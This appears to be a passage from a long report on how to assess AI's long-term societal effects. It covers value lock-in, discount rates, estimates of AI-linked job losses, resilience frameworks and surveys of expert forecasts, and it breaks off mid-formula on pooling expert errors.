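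The hardest condition to meet is a political one, that the institution has no rival strong enough to overthrow it. Japan's samurai order survived for centuries while outside pressure was weak, then collapsed soon after foreign warships arrived. Today several states have nuclear weapons, and none seems likely to hand control to a single world authority. But a regime could matter for a long-term assessment without ruling the world. If AI protected a national government against revolt and disputed successions, that government could last for a century even with hostile neighbours. This weaker form of lock-in requires fewer assumptions and deserves more of an assessor's attention than the version that lasts a million years.

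In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that nothing would last forever, because even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This objection makes no difference to an assessment that covers 100 or even 10,000 years. Hanson also notes that MacAskill's remedy for one kind of lock-in would require a central power strong enough to stop change for a while. Such a power might be very hard to remove.

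### Welfare and freedom

The formula for significance does not specify what a unit of value is. Under a welfare standard, an outcome is good to the extent that people's lives go better for them, which can be estimated by asking how satisfied they are with their lives. Fourie (2025), in *Beyond Risk*, proposes freedom as the standard instead. He points out that the European Union's AI Act sorts systems by risk but has no mechanism for assessing their benefits to society, and he wants a method that assesses both risks and benefits.

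Fourie divides freedom into capability, the conditions within people and organisations that enable them to act, and opportunity, the options their surroundings leave open. He draws on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who judge development by what people can do and be rather than by income alone. To make the idea usable, he takes 14 domains from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. He places seven of them, including nutrition, health and education, under capability and the other seven, including employment, equality and government, under opportunity.

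Assessors first describe who an AI system would affect in each domain and how. For each domain, they then multiply three scores: significance (from −2 to +2), scale (from 1 for fewer than 10,000 people to 5 for more than 10 million) and likelihood (from 1 to 5). The system's overall score is the sum over the domains. Outside experts, the system's developers and the people it affects each complete the exercise separately, and policymakers look into where their scores differ.

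Another invented case shows how the two standards can lead to different choices. A government is choosing between two AI systems. One assigns everybody a job that suits them, and nobody may refuse. It raises incomes a little, and average life satisfaction rises by 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. The other system only gives careers advice, and satisfaction rises by 0.1 points. A welfare assessor would choose the assigned jobs, which produce three times the gain. Under Fourie's method, with a likelihood of 4 throughout, the higher incomes from assigned jobs might add 1 × 5 × 4 = 20 points for prosperity, but the loss of choice would subtract 2 × 5 × 4 = 40 points for employment, for a total of −20. The advice service would score +20 for adding to people's options.

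Sen has argued that people adapt their hopes to their circumstances, so satisfied workers may still have lost something important. A defender of the welfare standard could reply that options nobody wants to use are worth little. This disagreement is about values, so better data would not resolve it. That is one reason to involve the public in choosing the standard. In the meantime, assessors can apply both standards and report where the ranking changes.

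Fourie's scoring system needs changes before anyone could use it for long-term assessment. It has no term for duration, so a harm that lasts five years and one that lasts 500 receive the same score. The scale factor also compresses large differences. An effect on 12 million people counts for five times as much as the same effect on 9,000, although it reaches more than 1,000 times as many people. Fourie calls his method a "proto-framework" and says its scores are meant to help people compare their judgements, not to measure impact objectively. The scores may be good enough for that purpose, but assessors should not add them up to decide which of two long-term outcomes is worse.

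### Distant effects that are unknown or fade

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves examines the objection that nobody can know whether an action's distant effects will be good or bad. Helping a stranger across the road, for example, slightly changes the timing of later events. This can affect which children are conceived, and so could alter the whole future population. But there is no reason to expect the result to be better rather than worse, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Greaves contrasts this with complex cluelessness, where there are real reasons on each side and no clear way to weigh them. Saving lives through charity, for example, could make the future population larger or smaller, and it is debatable whether a larger one would be better.

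Much of AI's long-term impact belongs to the complex case. Faster science, for example, could produce both cures and new weapons. It is better to try a range of defensible guesses at the probabilities, and see which conclusions hold for all of them, than to calculate expected value from a single best guess at each. Different assessors will make different best guesses, and their answers may reflect temperament more than evidence.

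Cluelessness is also a bigger problem for advice than for description. Most people would agree that a permanent tyranny is worse than a free society, even if they can't tell whether a particular AI law would make tyranny more likely. An assessment can therefore rank some distant outcomes with confidence without settling which policies would bring them about.

A separate objection is that effects fade, or "wash out". Clarke and Whittlestone give the example of Edison's light bulb, which somebody else would probably have invented soon afterwards if he had not. Fading can also be modelled as a fixed chance that an effect ends each year. If that chance is 2 percent, the effect lasts 50 years on average and has only a 13 percent chance of surviving for a century.

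MacAskill accepts that most effects may fade and looks for exceptions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an effect qualifies only if it depends on which path history takes, lasts about as long as extinction would and has a predictable expected value. His summary, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists developments that could produce such effects, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power and the widespread settlement of space. He thinks these developments are fairly likely within our lifetimes, but says he is not very confident.

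If he is right, timing matters a great deal. Clarke and Whittlestone note that AI tools that improved people's moral reasoning might have no lasting effect in ordinary times, because people would have made the same progress later. The same tools could matter for centuries if they arrived just before an irreversible decision, such as one about global institutions. But the reply works only if lock-in is possible, and nobody has observed an institution of the kind Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe. An assessor who forecasts effects beyond a century should therefore name the mechanism that would sustain them, and assume that they fade if there isn't one.

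### The horizon and the discount rate

A time horizon is the date after which assessors stop counting effects. With a 20-year horizon, the upper end of the period the OECD suggested to its experts, the slump in the earlier example still counts for 500 units of harm, but the surveillance law counts for only 80, so the shorter horizon reverses their ranking even though the evidence is the same.

Discounting has a similar but more gradual effect. Assessors give each year a fixed percentage less weight than the year before. At 3 percent a year, a harm 100 years away counts for about 5 percent as much as the same harm today. Economists discount for several reasons, which should be treated differently in an assessment of AI.

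One reason is impatience, the preference for having good things sooner. This makes sense for one person's savings, but between generations it means that someone's suffering matters less because they were born later. Nicholas Stern rejected this in his 2006 review of the economics of climate change and used a rate of 0.1 percent, to allow for the chance that humanity might not survive. His critic William Nordhaus used 1.5 percent, which is closer to what people's market behaviour implies. At Stern's rate, the surveillance law that would otherwise have arrived 300 years later is still worse than the slump, by about 1,040 units to 500. At Nordhaus's rate, the slump is worse, by 478 to 264.

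Another reason to discount is that future people may be richer, in which case an extra dollar would do less for them than for people now. This applies to money but not directly to welfare or freedom. It is also hard to apply to AI, because the discount rate then depends on the outcome being assessed. The OECD reports estimates ranging from a 1 percent rise in global output by 2033 to a speculative tenfold increase over decades. If the tenfold increase took 50 years, growth would average 4.7 percent a year, which would justify a high discount rate for money. But if a small group captured nearly all of the gains, most future people would not be richer, and a high rate would give too little weight to the losses of the poor.

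Assessors may also discount because an effect might have ended by a given date. The persistence factor already accounts for that possibility, so including it in the discount rate would count it twice.

No single time horizon or discount rate suits every user. A ministry planning school places has little use for estimates about the year 2200, while a body drafting rules for AI in government may be making choices that last that long. Assessors can serve both by reporting results for separate periods, such as the next 20 years, the rest of the century and everything after it. They can often estimate the size of effects in the first two periods, but for the last they can usually give only the direction of an effect, the mechanism that would make it last and the conditions under which that mechanism would fail. If they also calculate each result with no pure time preference and again at a rate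 like Nordhaus's, readers can see which conclusions depend on how much weight they give to people not yet born.

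## Recording the effects of AI already in use

Claims about AI's long-term effects on society have to start from its effects so far. Organisations record some of these when they review individual systems, and economists look for others in national statistics.

### Assessing one system at a time

HUDERIA is the Council of Europe's method for assessing how a single AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. If a city council wanted to buy software that ranks job applicants, its staff would first describe what the software is for, what data the supplier trained it on and who makes the final decision. This description may already reveal a risk. If the software learned from the records of people the city hired, and few of them had taken years off to raise children, it may rank applicants with career breaks too low.

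The staff then work out whom the software could affect, and ask some of those people, such as parents returning to work, what worries them. They rate the severity and likelihood of each possible harm. Severity depends on how badly the harm would hurt someone, how many people it would affect and whether anyone could undo it. An unfair rejection is serious, but the applicant can usually look for work elsewhere, so the council might rate it as moderate. Next, the staff write a mitigation plan. They should avoid the harm if they can, reduce it if they can't, and otherwise put things right or compensate people. For example, they might have a person read every application that shows a career break. They repeat the review once the software is in use, because the supplier may update the model or a different mix of people may start to apply.

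The Council of Europe's committee on AI adopted HUDERIA in November 2024 as voluntary guidance. It supports the Council's treaty on AI, but governments that join the treaty may use other methods. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in May 2025, offers similar voluntary guidance. Of the three, only the European Union's AI Act creates a legal duty. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights and send the results to a regulator. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest, so a later date may now apply.

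Even a careful review can mislead when many organisations use the same system. The council rated an unfair rejection as moderate because applicants could look elsewhere. Suppose the software wrongly rejects one in five qualified applicants with a career break, and one such applicant tries five employers. The chance that all five wrongly reject her is 1 in 3,125 if they use different methods that make unrelated mistakes at this rate, but 1 in 5 if they all use the same software and it repeats its mistake. Each employer may have described its own use accurately, but each also assumed the others would give her a fresh chance.

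Some effects of AI have no obvious victim to consult. An accounting firm that gives its staff AI tools might decide not to replace two juniors who leave. The firm has dismissed nobody, and the graduates it would have hired don't know what they have missed. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that new threats may also emerge after deployment when AI agents interact, even if developers understand each agent well. A regulator that collected impact assessments could at least see how many organisations depended on the same supplier. It would need statistics on the whole labour market to find out what happened to the graduates.

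### Two estimates of American job losses

The investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 US layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The bank included a cut only if the company announced it and named AI as the reason (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if employment had followed its 2005–2019 trend (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The country has about 31.9 million such jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have had on that trend.

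Neither figure isolates AI's effect, because that requires knowing what would have happened without AI. Goldman's count relies on the companies' own judgement of this. Reading it as the number of jobs lost to AI assumes that all of those jobs would otherwise have survived and that AI eliminated no others without an announcement.

The second assumption is wrong. Mint's *Corporate-speak is masking the impact of AI on job losses* (2026), an opinion column, describes how firms shrink by not replacing people who leave. Wells Fargo's headcount fell by about 8 percent in a year, after its chief executive said the bank would use attrition to reduce staff. Nobody outside the bank can tell how much of the drop is due to AI. Other firms talk about "delayering" instead of naming AI.

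The count could also be too high. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or dismiss people to pay for AI investment rather than because AI can do their work. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) adds that the figure does not confirm that the announced cuts took place.

Such figures are unstable. In a separate count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, employers cited AI for 38,579 job cuts in May 2026, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. Companies' use of AI did not fall and rise in this way, so the swings probably reflect when companies announced cuts and the reasons they chose to give.

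The Burning Glass estimate avoids this problem because it counts people whom firms never hired. But it also includes the effects of everything else that has changed since 2019, such as higher interest rates and the end of a huge pandemic hiring spree, both of which the researchers mention. The estimate also depends on the assumed growth rate. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly than the 2005–2019 trend for the seven years after 2019, the gap would shrink by about 700,000 jobs, nearly half of the total.

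Irwin and Brown also describe a more informative comparison from the same report. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed across the wider economy. This makes a general slowdown a less likely explanation, though industries that use a lot of AI may also have hired unusually many juniors during the pandemic. Independent researchers should repeat the analysis, partly because RAISE US has a stake in the subject. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026).

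AI also creates jobs. Goldman estimates that construction work linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the industry's broader trend since 2022 would imply. Subtracting the 208,000 announced layoffs from this figure would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the estimate measures a difference from a trend, not a count of jobs added. The construction jobs also end when the data centres are finished.

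### Studies with a comparison group

Economists can better isolate AI's effect by comparing workers who are more exposed to it with similar workers who are less exposed. If high interest rates hurt both groups equally, they don't affect the difference between the groups.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the US government's household survey. *AI and employment* (IT-Online, 2026) describes AI-LERT, an indicator that the credit insurer Coface and a French research group calculate from vacancies registered with France's public employment service. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, examines pay and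 employment.

| Study | Groups compared | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US workers aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations, up to September 2025 | Employment in exposed occupations fell 16 percent in relative terms; experienced workers' employment was stable |
| IT-Online | French vacancies in more and less exposed occupations in the same sector, from late 2022 to late 2026 | Each extra 10 percentage points of exposure went with 12.4 percent lower growth in vacancies |
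| Fairlie and Wu | Recent US graduates, older graduates and young workers without degrees, summer 2026 | No significant relative rise in graduates' unemployment |
| Edlich and Slok | 321 US occupations with more and less AI use, 2015 to 2025 | Real wage growth fell 6.7 percent in high-use occupations; no detectable effect on employment |

Some of these findings only appear to conflict. The French shortfall affects jobs at every level of experience, while the American losses fall on the young. Both would happen if firms kept their experienced staff but hired fewer people of any age. Unemployment need not rise if graduates find other work.

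The findings on pay are harder to reconcile. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that firms have adjusted mainly through employment rather than pay, whereas Edlich and Slok find the reverse. Edlich and Slok may see no effect on employment because occupation-wide totals could hide losses among the young. But having fewer low-paid juniors should raise a firm's average pay, so this doesn't explain the slower wage growth. That slowdown is concentrated among low earners, whose pay had risen unusually fast in 2021 and 2022, and the end of that boom may account for part of it. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues deserves more weight because it follows individual workers, adjusts for shocks that hit a whole firm, and gets similar results when it leaves out technology companies.

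Comparison groups do not fully separate AI's effect from other causes, because exposed occupations have other things in common, such as work that people can do from home. Fairlie and Wu find some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was linked to the availability of remote work, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a decline when they exclude such jobs. Comparing recent graduates with older ones will also understate the damage if older graduates lose work to AI too. The French researchers found no significant relationship between exposure and vacancies before ChatGPT appeared, and a gap opened within a year. That timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but they say that they cannot isolate its contribution.

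The evidence suggests that AI has slowed hiring in exposed occupations, but its effect on total employment still looks small. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) describes an OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. In the past year, 11 percent of firms that used AI had cut staff, compared with 12 percent of those that did not. That comparison is weak on its own, because growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI. But of the AI-using firms that cut staff, only 9 percent said AI had played an important part in the cuts.

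Goldman Sachs' *The jobs AI is likely to boost and those it may disrupt* estimates that AI reduced US job growth by about 16,000 a month over a year. The bank's economists think the true effect was probably smaller, since their model does not fully capture hiring for data centres. At 16,000 a month, the total over the four years since ChatGPT's release would be about 770,000 jobs, roughly half of the Burning Glass gap.

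### Records of AI use

Most early studies of exposure relied on experts' judgements about which tasks AI could perform. Edlich and Slok instead used the Anthropic Economic Index, for which Anthropic sorts conversations with its chatbot Claude by the work tasks they involve. The index can show that people in an occupation actually use AI, and what they use it for.

But the index covers only one company's customers. It leaves out clerks who use a rival chatbot and people who have lost their jobs. The Turkish news report *ABD'de yapay zeka kaynaklı istihdam kaybı rekor seviyeye ulaştı*, from TRT Haber, describes a survey of about 9,700 active Claude users in the index's June 2026 edition. About half said they already delegated at least 50 percent of their workload to AI, and the heaviest users were the most optimistic about their careers. If 30 of 100 translators lost their jobs to AI and stopped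 paying for Claude, a survey of the other 70 could find that all of them were content.

Official surveys also include non-users. The US Census Bureau finds that 25 percent of American workplaces use AI, far below the 88 percent of surveyed organisations in Stanford's AI Index. The two surveys cover different populations, and most workplaces are small. But in November 2025 the bureau widened its question to cover AI use in any business function, so analysts cannot directly compare earlier and later answers.

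### Measuring the ability to cope

How much harm an AI system does depends partly on where people use it. A tool that helps criminals break into computers is more dangerous in a country whose hospitals rarely update their software. Tests of the model alone cannot reveal this difference, which researchers call the "context gap". In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose to fill this gap by measuring the society instead of the harm.

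The SCAF framework has three groups of indicators. Vulnerability covers the background conditions that expose a country to harm, such as how heavily it relies on digital services. Coping capacity covers what helps it respond and recover straight after a shock, such as emergency services and stocks of medicine. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term measures, such as training cybersecurity specialists or screening orders for synthetic DNA. For each risk, assessors choose quantities they can measure, or ask officials and experts to fill in questionnaires. Governments can act on the results before a harm occurs, which they cannot do with statistics on layoffs.

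Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyber, chemical and biological risks. They found specific weaknesses, including in medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. But they had no agreed standard of adequate resilience and no scores for other countries, so they could not say whether Australia was well enough prepared overall.

Good scores also may not predict good outcomes. One of their sources was the Global Health Security Index, whose 2019 edition ranked the United States first in the world for pandemic preparedness. COVID-19 then killed more than a million Americans. Similarly, an assessor looking at job losses might count places on retraining courses as adaptive capacity, yet TRT Haber reports a Brookings Institution finding that 60 years of federal training programmes produced no statistically significant gain in participants' employment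 or earnings. RAISE US plans to judge its pilot schemes by whether people get and keep jobs, which is a better indicator than enrolment.

Simons and colleagues adapted SCAF to assess how a company affects society's resilience, and tried it on Microsoft. They defined 16 indicators, mostly from the University of California, Berkeley's risk-management advice for AI agents. They then searched 21 public Microsoft documents for 306 keywords, read the matching passages and assigned 142 of them to the indicators.

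Microsoft's documents were most thorough on measures that fit its product strategy, such as giving each agent a verifiable identity and selling security tools. They were weaker on measures that could cost it money or limit its freedom, such as fixed limits on dangerous capabilities, public reporting of incidents and compensation for people whom agents harm. The company was also increasing society's exposure by promoting highly autonomous "digital workers".

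This pattern is plausible, but it describes what Microsoft has published, not what the company does. Simons and colleagues did not verify that the measures worked or have independent coders repeat the classification. They write that the documents contain no discussion of rapid intervention, yet their evidence table lists a Microsoft tool that detects and stops risky agent actions. A second coder might have caught this inconsistency. No one has shown that companies with better profiles have fewer accidents. Simons and colleagues suggest testing this against databases of AI incidents.

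### What long-run monitoring would require

Present data can show that something has changed, but a long-term claim also needs evidence that the change lasts. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found such evidence for the "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports into the United States in the 2000s. They compared districts that competed heavily with Chinese factories to districts that did not, and found that employment in the first group was still depressed more than a decade later. They could make this comparison because official statistics recorded jobs in the same places before, during and after the shock.

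For AI, the baseline is the most urgent part to record because people who don't use it are becoming harder to find. The French indicator works because the employment service was already recording vacancies in 2022.

Once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers will have to rely on differences in how much people use it or when they started. A developer could help by offering a new tool to a random half of its business customers six months early. This experiment would show the tool's effects over those months, but not over decades, since few companies would agree to wait that long.

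To learn whether AI's effects last, researchers have to follow the same people over time. Someone who failed to get a first programming job in 2025 may have caught up by 2035, or may still earn less than slightly older colleagues. Employers that stopped training juniors may by then be short of experienced staff. Researchers should ask the same questions each time and, when they have to change one, ask the same people both versions for a while. SCAF would also need to be repeated, because a single assessment cannot show whether a country is becoming more or less resilient.

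Much of the necessary data belongs to companies. ADP has payroll records and AI developers know which customers use their tools, but neither can see how AI use affects employment. A national statistics office could link the two sets of records under confidentiality rules and publish only totals. It would probably need a legal right to the data, or contracts lasting many years, because a company that shares its records voluntarily can stop at any time and has most reason to do so when the results begin to look bad for it.

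## Collecting expert judgement

Records of jobs and AI use stop at the present, so to look further ahead, assessors often ask experts, a practice called expert elicitation. It can cover questions on which nobody has data, such as whether AI will help governments suppress opposition in 2040. But the result depends on which experts the assessors choose, how they word the questions, whether the experts can revise their answers, and how the assessors combine the answers.

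### Pooling the answers

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe this century, and answer 1, 2, 3, 4 and 40 percent. The median, or middle answer, is 3 percent. The mean is 10 percent, higher than four of the five answers. If the most worried expert answered 90 percent instead, the mean would rise to 20 percent and the median would stay at 3 percent.

The median describes a typical expert, and one careless answer cannot move it far. The mean is more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention when nobody knows which expert is right, because it gives weight to the chance that the few who see a large danger are correct. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,321 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 16.2 percent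 and the median 5 percent. A headline could accurately use either figure, so assessors should publish both, along with the full spread of answers.

Dates are harder to pool, because each expert is also unsure of their own answer. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three points, such as the years by which an event had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of happening. They fitted a smooth curve to each researcher's points and averaged the curves. If one researcher gives an event a 90 percent chance by 2040 and another gives it 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, although neither thinks the odds are even. The survey's best-known dates are the years in which this average reached 50 percent, though people often describe them as the median researcher's answers.

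### Two dates 69 years apart

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed 18,459 researchers who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and offered them $50 to take a survey. Of these, 2,778 (15 percent) responded. A journal published the results in 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still considered the survey the most recent large one of its kind.

The survey's 50 percent date of 2047 was for "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That date was 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The date of 2116 was for "full automation of labour", when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two dates should be close together, because a machine that can do every task a surgeon does can presumably do the surgeon's job.

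Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, although both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some may have ignored this instruction, and Grace and colleagues suggest other reasons. Only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about all occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking about particular jobs may have brought obstacles to mind. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had already reported the gap in the first wave, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. Since nobody knows its cause, an assessor should not treat the 69 years as an estimate of how long AI will take to spread through the economy.

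The form of a question also affects the answers. Half of the researchers gave years for fixed probabilities, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The first group forecast high-level machine intelligence in 17 years, and the second group in 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally, and the date of 2047 depends on that choice. They could still detect a change in opinion because they had used the same wording before. Even the 34-year forecast was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years made in 2022.

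Framing can distort estimates of rare events far more. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of the odds of unlikely events gave estimates nearly a million times lower.

### Revising answers in rounds

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see how the rest of the group answered and why, and may then revise their answers. This can remove disagreements that come from misreading a question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of risk, run in three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries. Each expert estimated the severity only of risks they said they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

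For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that might occur within five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to things like democracy. They did this once on the assumption that nobody would add new safeguards against AI risks, and again on the assumption that governments and organisations would take "pragmatic", cost-effective measures. These five risks had the highest average severity without new safeguards:

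| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

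The order of the five means little, because their severity scores differ by only 0.05 points. In the scenario with pragmatic measures, the risk from competition falls below 10 percent, while environmental harm (12 percent) and inequality and unemployment (11 percent) stay above that level. Experts may think that governments can restrain competition more easily than they can reduce inequality. But Saeri and colleagues described the measures in a single sentence, so the experts may have imagined different policies.

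The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if no new safeguards are introduced. These risks are not independent, and some overlap. For example, a bioweapon designed with AI could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that period would be at least 85 percent. The threshold is lower than the word "catastrophic" suggests, since Hurricane Katrina alone caused more than $100 billion of damage.

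The sample may be more worried than AI experts in general. Saeri and colleagues tracked 826 people who were invited directly or nominated by colleagues, and 163 of them (20 percent) took part. The other 109 participants came through a public sign-up form and professional networks, for which there is no response rate. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks probably take those risks seriously, and they may be especially concerned about the ones they specialise in. Most participants (79 percent) were from Europe or North America, and 79 percent of participants completed all three rounds.

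Revision can also make a group look more certain than it should be. Suppose the expert who answered 40 percent in the earlier example sees that she is alone and lowers her answer to 10. The mean drops from 10 percent to 4. This is progress if a colleague's argument changed her mind, but if she only wanted to fit in, the group has lost its only warning. Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform but does not remove it. A Delphi report should therefore show the first-round answers alongside the final ones, with the reasons people gave for any changes.

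### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has 339 experts, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and answers a new set of questions each month. The institute puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting competitions. Not everyone answers every month. The institute's *Wave 2* (2025) drew on 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

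Asking the same people again shows whether opinions have changed or only the sample has. In spring 2026, the panel again answered a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040. The question used a scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of those who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals' answers changed by no more than one level.

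The same wave defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such AI existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050. Someone who gave both answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at half of 80 percent, which is 40 percent rather than 50.

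Two later waves from the Forecasting Research Institute compared futures in which AI progresses slowly or rapidly up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks in the rapid one. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers harms, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers benefits.

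| Median expert's forecast | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy in 2100 | 85 years | 95 years |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Chance by 2100 of an AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2% | 10% |

The panel also expects people to rely on AI more. Experts estimate that the average American chatbot user would have to be paid about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. Yet they expect average life satisfaction worldwide, now 5.44 on a ten-point scale, to reach only about 5.5 or 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advances. An assessor using these forecasts would conclude that the speed of AI progress matters a great deal if outcomes are judged by years of life, but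 hardly at all if they are judged by life satisfaction.

The differences between the columns are not estimates of AI's own effect, because a world with rapid AI progress might also be richer or more peaceful for other reasons, which could also reduce deaths. The forecasts may already be out of date, since the later of the two waves closed in July 2026, two months before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set its records in mathematics. Assessors could update them cheaply by asking AI forecasters, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, these systems match the best humans only on ordinary questions and are unproven on conditional ones like these.

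LEAP has also had trouble with wording. According to its first report, the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that AI progress would be "rapid" by 2030. But the question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of events. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, showed that an expert's forecast of the vote can differ from her estimate of the chance of rapid progress. Suppose she thinks rapid progress has a 23 percent chance. She expects 90 percent of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20 percent to choose it if it doesn't. Her best forecast of the vote is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent, well above the 23 percent chance she gives to rapid progress.

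The institute corrected the report. The institute had a good reason for the unusual wording, because in 2030 it can count votes, but people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. However, at least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question, and others probably did too. It would be better to ask experts for their own belief as well as their forecast of the vote, as titotal recommends.

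### Who is an expert on society?

Grace and colleagues also asked AI researchers about dangers to society over the next 30 years. Of those who answered, 73 percent said that authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71 percent said the same of AI worsening economic inequality. AI researchers know what the technology can do, but these outcomes also depend on armies, courts and tax systems, which they have no special training in. When the survey asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, they most often named computing and mathematical jobs. They may have had good reasons, or they may have seen the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other people's.

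LEAP's mix of experts is broader, which makes a difference. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), economists expected AI to be far more capable by 2030 but economic growth to stay close to its historical trend. Still, LEAP has no separate group for historians, sociologists or political scientists, who study how institutions last or collapse.

Even among AI specialists, the choice of sample can change the forecast. According to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), 72 of the 170 respondents to an earlier survey on human-level AI came from a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited AI researchers. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed attendees at three conferences, and those at the conference on human-level AI expected it sooner than the others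 did. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose a career in it, so surveying only AGI specialists biases the forecast toward earlier dates.

Survey results can differ for reasons other than who was sampled. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 33 percent of AI practitioners had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact, compared with 56 percent of experts in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey. The public was also less favourable in the newer survey (10 percent, compared with 17 percent in Pew's), so timing or wording may explain part of the gap between the experts.

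A low response rate can allow large bias in a survey's results. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI. If none of the 85 percent who did not respond agreed with them, the true share among those invited would be about 6 percent. If all of them agreed, it would be 91 percent. Neither extreme is plausible. Grace and colleagues kept their invitation vague to avoid attracting only people who were worried, and they found no signs of response bias large enough to change the results much. Still, the 38 percent figure is more reliable for the respondents than for the field as a whole.

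### How much agreement is worth

Averaging many opinions improves a forecast only if the experts make different mistakes. Suppose each expert's error has a standard deviation of σ, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of ρ. The error of the average of *n* experts then has a standard deviation of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

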